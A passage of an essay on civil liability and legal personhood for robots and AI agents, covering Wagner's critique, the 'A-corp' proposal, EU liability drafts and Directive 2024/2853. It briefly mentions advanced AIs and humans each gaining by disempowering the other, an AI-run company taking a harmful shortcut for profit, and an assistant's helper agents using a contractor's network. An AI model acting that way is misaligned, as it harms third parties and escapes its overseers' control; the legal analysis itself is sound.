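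By Wagner's reasoning, this is a bad arrangement. An LLC needs hardly any capital, and once the founder has left, it has no shareholders who would lose money from a judgment against it and might therefore press for more care. But the liability shield is narrower than the one Wagner fears, because a manufacturer that sold the LLC a defective program is still liable for the defect. Bayern's method therefore mainly removes the user as a potential defendant. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime.

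### Would an AI respond to the threat of damages?

Wagner also objects that a robot doesn't respond to the threat of damages. This is plainly true of a robot lawnmower, but some scholars now argue that it isn't true of AI agents that pursue goals.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want AI systems to be able to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (claims for damages for wrongful harm). They are more concerned with catastrophes than accidents. They argue that without such rights, humans and advanced AIs would each do best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, even though the conflict would be damaging. Their proposal also bears on Wagner's point about robots that own nothing, since an AI with property could lose it in a lawsuit.

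Arbel and colleagues apply this to liability by proposing an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Whatever an AI does with the company's secure digital key counts as the company's act. The company holds the money and computing power that its AIs need. If it has to pay damages, the AIs have less of both and are less likely to achieve their goals, whatever those are. For the argument to work, the AIs only have to plan around that loss. They don't have to be conscious or fear courts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that assets listed in a registered company's name are visible, so the law can confiscate them.

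Arbel and colleagues offer as evidence an online simulation in which real language models adjust their behaviour as the legal incentives change. This is some reason to doubt that Wagner's objection holds for every AI system. It is much weaker evidence that an agent will detect a legal risk nobody has mentioned during a job, or adjust its behaviour because of a judgment that would come three years after the job is done.

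Limited assets weaken the incentive further. Suppose an A-corp with €100,000 can earn another €30,000 by taking a shortcut that has a one in five chance of causing €200,000 of harm. The expected harm is €40,000, which is more than the shortcut earns. But a court can take at most the €130,000 that the company would then own, so the company's expected loss is only €26,000 and it comes out €4,000 ahead on average. Arbel and colleagues could reply that the AIs would lose more than money, because a company with no assets can't keep running them. This reply holds up well for agents with long-term plans but poorly for agents that only have to finish a task within a few days.

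Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the A-corp's owners, who would normally lose no more than their stake. Courts could make owners pay more if they had underfunded the company or told it to do wrong, and anyone who negligently created a harmful AI would remain liable. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented deters nothing. Such liability wouldn't make owners supervise their agents more carefully, but it would give them a reason to run fewer.

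Limited liability would also encourage people to use A-corps, which Arbel and colleagues count in its favour. That encouragement would come partly at victims' expense. But they argue for limited liability openly, as Wagner asked, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt argues that incentives designed for people don't readily carry over to AI agents, which have no self-interest unless someone builds it in. Developers may eventually be able to do that, but an agent that pursues its own financial interests could be harder to align with what its user wants. Robots also often cause accidents because they lack competence. The delivery robot that drives into a glass door does so because it failed to recognise the door, not because it judged the damages worth paying. Only someone who can improve the robot or keep it away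 from glass doors can prevent the next collision.

Holding the people behind an agent liable remains useful even when the agent takes penalties into account in its planning. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, considers companies with AI managers that are legal persons. He argues that owners would help keep those managers in line by monitoring them closely, because the owners themselves might be liable to third parties. An owner who can lose only a small stake has much less reason to monitor.

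## What European lawmakers chose after 2017

Nathalie Nevejans, a law scholar at the University of Artois in France, wrote *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned. She urged members to resist calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction", but the Parliament kept the idea. In 2018 she wrote an open letter against it. The Commission was then drafting its first AI strategy, and when Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign the letter, she warned that the strategy might include legal personality for robots.

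Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts in fields from robotics to medicine had signed by 13 April. They called an electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". According to RENFORCE Blog (2018), they disputed the premise that nobody could hold a human being liable for what a self-learning robot does. They also argued that the existing kinds of legal person don't fit robots, because a robot with the status of a human being would hold human rights, and a company needs people to represent and direct it.

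The argument about existing kinds of legal person is a good reason not to copy company law, but lawmakers don't have to copy an existing model. Wagner's liability subject would have one duty and no rights, so it wouldn't threaten human rights or need a board of directors. The signatories' better argument, which Wagner also makes, is that there are already people to sue.

The Commission published its strategy on 25 April 2018 without proposing a legal status for robots. It hadn't proposed one in the fourteen months before the letter either, so the omission doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's mind.

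### What the Commission's experts advised

The Commission also set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* in November 2019, less than three weeks after *Robot, Inc.* appeared. The experts concluded that autonomous systems didn't need legal personality. They imagined a self-driving car that was liable in place of its operator. If the car had enough assets or insurance to pay what victims receive today, making it a person would be a formality. If it had less, victims would seek compensation from whoever benefited from the car, and courts would have to decide when to allow such claims, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil".

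They cited Wagner's German chapter in a footnote to this discussion, so they knew his work, but the citation doesn't show that it persuaded them.

They disagreed with Wagner about operators, the people who control the risk of running a machine and benefit from it. They thought operators should be strictly liable for machines that move through public places and can do serious damage, such as drones and delivery robots above a certain weight and speed. They thought strict liability was less suitable for smart home appliances and for surgical robots, which endanger only a few people who usually have a contract with the hospital.

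An autonomous system may have two operators. With a self-driving car, the owner is the "frontend operator" because she decides when and where it goes, and the company that keeps updating its maps and software is the "backend operator". The experts would have made whichever had more control strictly liable. For fully self-driving cars, they suggested that lawmakers could hold the company that runs the system liable, which would often be the company Wagner calls the manufacturer. Wagner and the experts therefore disagree less about cars than about machines that their owners control closely.

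The experts wanted compulsory insurance where harm was likely to be frequent or severe and operators probably couldn't pay for it. They didn't think insurance could replace liability rules, since an insurer that has paid a victim needs to know who it can recover the money from.

Their advice on evidence was more original. Producers would have to fit recorders where the data would typically be needed to explain an accident and the cost was proportionate. Suppose a delivery robot without a recorder hits a cyclist, and the case depends on whether it braked. The court would presume that it hadn't, unless the defendant proved otherwise. An operator who had to pay because of that presumption could recover the money from the producer who left out the recorder.

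The experts also proposed a rule for firms that cooperate to supply what is in effect one product. If the victim can show that one of the parts caused her injury in a way that makes its supplier liable, but can't show which part, she could claim the full amount from any of the firms. This would let her sue a single defendant without the law creating a new legal person. It might not help the passer-by outside the café, because the café owner combined the parts himself and their makers may never have worked together.

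### The Parliament's draft of October 2020

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament rejected legal personality for AI systems. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), it called such personality unnecessary because the harm these systems do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It acknowledged that a victim might be unable to trace the harm to a particular human decision, which had been an argument for electronic persons in 2017. It proposed to deal with this difficulty by making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable.

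They attached a draft regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state. It had two sets of rules:

| | High-risk systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| When the operator pays | Even if he was careful | Unless he proves that he was careful |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Not required by the draft |
| Maximum for death or injury | €2 million | Set by national law |
| Maximum for property damage | €1 million | Set by national law |

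A system was "high-risk" if it worked autonomously and had a significant potential to harm people at random, beyond what one could reasonably expect. An annex was supposed to list all such systems, but the members left it blank, so it is unclear from the draft whether a delivery robot would have counted as high-risk.

For other systems, an operator could have avoided liability by showing that he had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates, but not by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. If a hacker had interfered with the system and was untraceable or had no money, the operator would have had to pay.

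The €2 million maximum covered everyone injured in the same incident. If a high-risk robot had injured two children who each needed lifelong care costing €1,505,000, they would have split the €2 million and each been €505,000 short. They could still have sued the manufacturer if the robot was defective. The maximum was less than half the €5 million that German law sets for the keeper of an ordinary car. Unlike the limits Wagner called buried, these limits were stated openly, so anyone could debate them.

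The draft was less clear about manufacturers, and Zech notes in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability* that it didn't conclusively settle what they were responsible for. A backend operator who was also the producer would have come under product liability law, which requires a defect, but the draft's stricter rules would have applied if a single company both made and operated the system. A company that ran its own high-risk delivery robots would therefore have paid for every accident, while one that sold the same robots and kept updating them might have paid only for accidents caused by defects. This would have given manufacturers a reason to sell robots instead of operating them.

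### Should the operator pay?

Wagner criticised the draft in a 2021 chapter of *Law by Algorithm* and again in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022). In the later work, he compared the user of a self-driving car to a passenger on a bus. Nobody would make the passenger pay if the bus hit someone, and he saw no more reason to make the car's user pay when she controls neither its speed nor its direction. He called stricter liability for operators "simply counterproductive" and hoped that the Parliament's approach would not be revived.

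The bus comparison is a little unfair, because a passenger doesn't decide whether the bus runs, while a robot's operator decides whether to send it through a crowded market or wait until the stalls have closed. The members also pointed out that the operator is often the first person a victim can find. The victim may not know who wrote the software and has no contract with anyone involved.

The best argument for operator liability concerns accidents that happen without a defect. After the software fix, the fleet of 10,000 robots still causes €1 million of harm a year, and under product liability the victims bear that loss if the owners are careful. If the Parliament's draft had become law and covered these robots, the owners would have paid €100 per robot each year, and some would have used their robots less.

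Wagner answers that manufacturers can deal with overuse by charging according to how much people use the machine. But a manufacturer has a reason to include the remaining harm in its price only if it has to pay for that harm, and on Wagner's own reading, product liability doesn't make a careful manufacturer pay. His answer therefore works if manufacturers are liable for all the remaining accidents, as Guerra and colleagues propose, but not under the law he was defending.

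The draft would have imposed the same strict liability on a household as on a logistics company. It adjusted the duty of care to the operator's expertise, but that duty matters only for systems that aren't high-risk. A rule limited to professional operators would have kept most of the benefits and avoided much of Wagner's objection.

### Two proposals, one of them withdrawn

On 28 September 2022, the date on its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive and a new Product Liability Directive. Both mainly targeted manufacturers, and neither created electronic persons.

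The AI Liability Directive would have left national law to determine who owes damages and for what. It dealt only with proof in fault-based claims. A court could have ordered the provider or professional user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and would have presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the breach caused the harm.

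Wagner doubted that the EU needed this second directive, because its rules closely resembled those in the product liability proposal and were harder to understand. He was right that the two overlapped for injuries caused by defective machines, but the directive would also have helped people whom product liability doesn't protect, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment program. She has no injury or property damage, and she may need the employer's records to prove any wrongdoing.

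In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That July, the European Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study of the EU's liability rules. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, the study found both 2022 instruments inadequate for high-risk AI and called for a separate strict liability regime. Strict liability for AI therefore still has supporters in Brussels, although the study is not a legislative proposal.

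### What changes on 9 December 2026

The product liability proposal did become law, as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive originally covered products placed on the market after that date, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December 2026". Robots already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, so courts will apply both directives for years.

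Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. This matters most when the robot's manufacturer didn't write the faulty program, because the victim can also sue the company that did. Wagner supported the change but would have started with standard software and left out programs written for a single customer. He also wanted an explicit exception for open-source software, which the Commission had mentioned only in the preamble to its proposal. The final text explicitly exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

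The new rules also extend the manufacturer's liability past the date of sale where it keeps control of the robot. Under the 1985 directive, a court asked whether the robot was defective when it first went on the market. Now the manufacturer is also liable if it sends out a faulty update or fails to send one needed to keep the robot safe. Wagner points out that the Commission's proposal left open how long this duty lasts.

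It's also unclear which updates the duty covers. If hackers find a way to disable the brakes, the manufacturer clearly has to fix the vulnerability. But its engineers might discover the €500,000 fix three years after the sale, when the robots are still as safe as when they were sold. The directive requires updates that maintain safety, and a product isn't defective merely because a better version or an upgrade exists. The manufacturer could therefore argue that the fix is an improvement it doesn't owe existing owners. By Wagner's standard, it should make the fix because doing so costs less than the harm it prevents.

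### Proving the case

The victim still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but she gets more help. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The robot that drives into a glass door in good light would probably count as an obvious malfunction, but the manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption.

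If the robot was defective and the claimant's injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. According to EUbusiness, a claimant who still faces excessive difficulty proving her case can succeed by showing that a defect was likely or that it was a likely cause.

Wagner wanted to remove this last rule from the proposal. If the manufacturer has disclosed everything, the robot didn't malfunction and it complied with the safety rules, he sees no basis for calling a defect likely. But a learning system may cause an accident that no single line of code or log entry explains. Accident records could then provide that basis, for example if that robot model hits three times as many people as similar robots in similar streets.

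Under the directive, an algorithm must provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts will have to work out how safe that is. Lawmakers kept a defence that the 2019 experts wanted to drop. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

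### Harm the directive leaves out

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data. But only human beings can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. If the robot smashes a pedestrian's phone and then a shop's glass door, the pedestrian can claim for the phone, while the company that owns the shop has to rely on national law for the door. Wagner would abolish this distinction because the manufacturer's precautions protect both owners, and it has less reason to take them if it has to compensate only one.

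The distinction matters even more for software agents. An agent that books the wrong flights or deletes a company's customer files is a product under the new rules, but those rules don't cover purely financial losses or damage to business data. The defence contractor whose network the household assistant's helpers used would have the same problem. Victims of much of the harm that agents are likely to do will depend on contracts and national fault-based law, and the withdrawn directive would have helped them with fault-based claims.

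Member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability. Germany, for example, has to remove the €85 million limit for personal injury from its Product Liability Act.

| | Wagner's recommendation | EU law from 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood | None for now, and never without funding | None |
| Software | A product, starting with standard software | A product, except non-commercial open-source software |
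| Burden of proof | Disclosure and presumptions, but no extra rule for complex cases | Disclosure and presumptions, with the extra rule |
| User liability | Fault-based, with existing strict liability for car keepers | Left to national law |
| Caps | None on product liability | None |

The match is close, but it isn't evidence that Wagner caused it. In his 2022 article, he commented on proposals the Commission had already published, and many others had argued for including software.

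### Personhood in 2026

EU lawmakers settled the question of robot personhood by requiring someone other than the robot to pay for the harm it causes. Some American states have expressly ruled out AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's ban also covers land, bodies of water, weather and plants, so Utah's lawmakers were responding as much to campaigns for the rights of nature as to AI.

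These laws prevent the outcome Wagner feared, in which the only debtor is a machine with no assets, but they don't specify who pays instead. They may not stop Bayern's LLC or the A-corp, because in both arrangements the legal person is a company and the AI only runs it.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.
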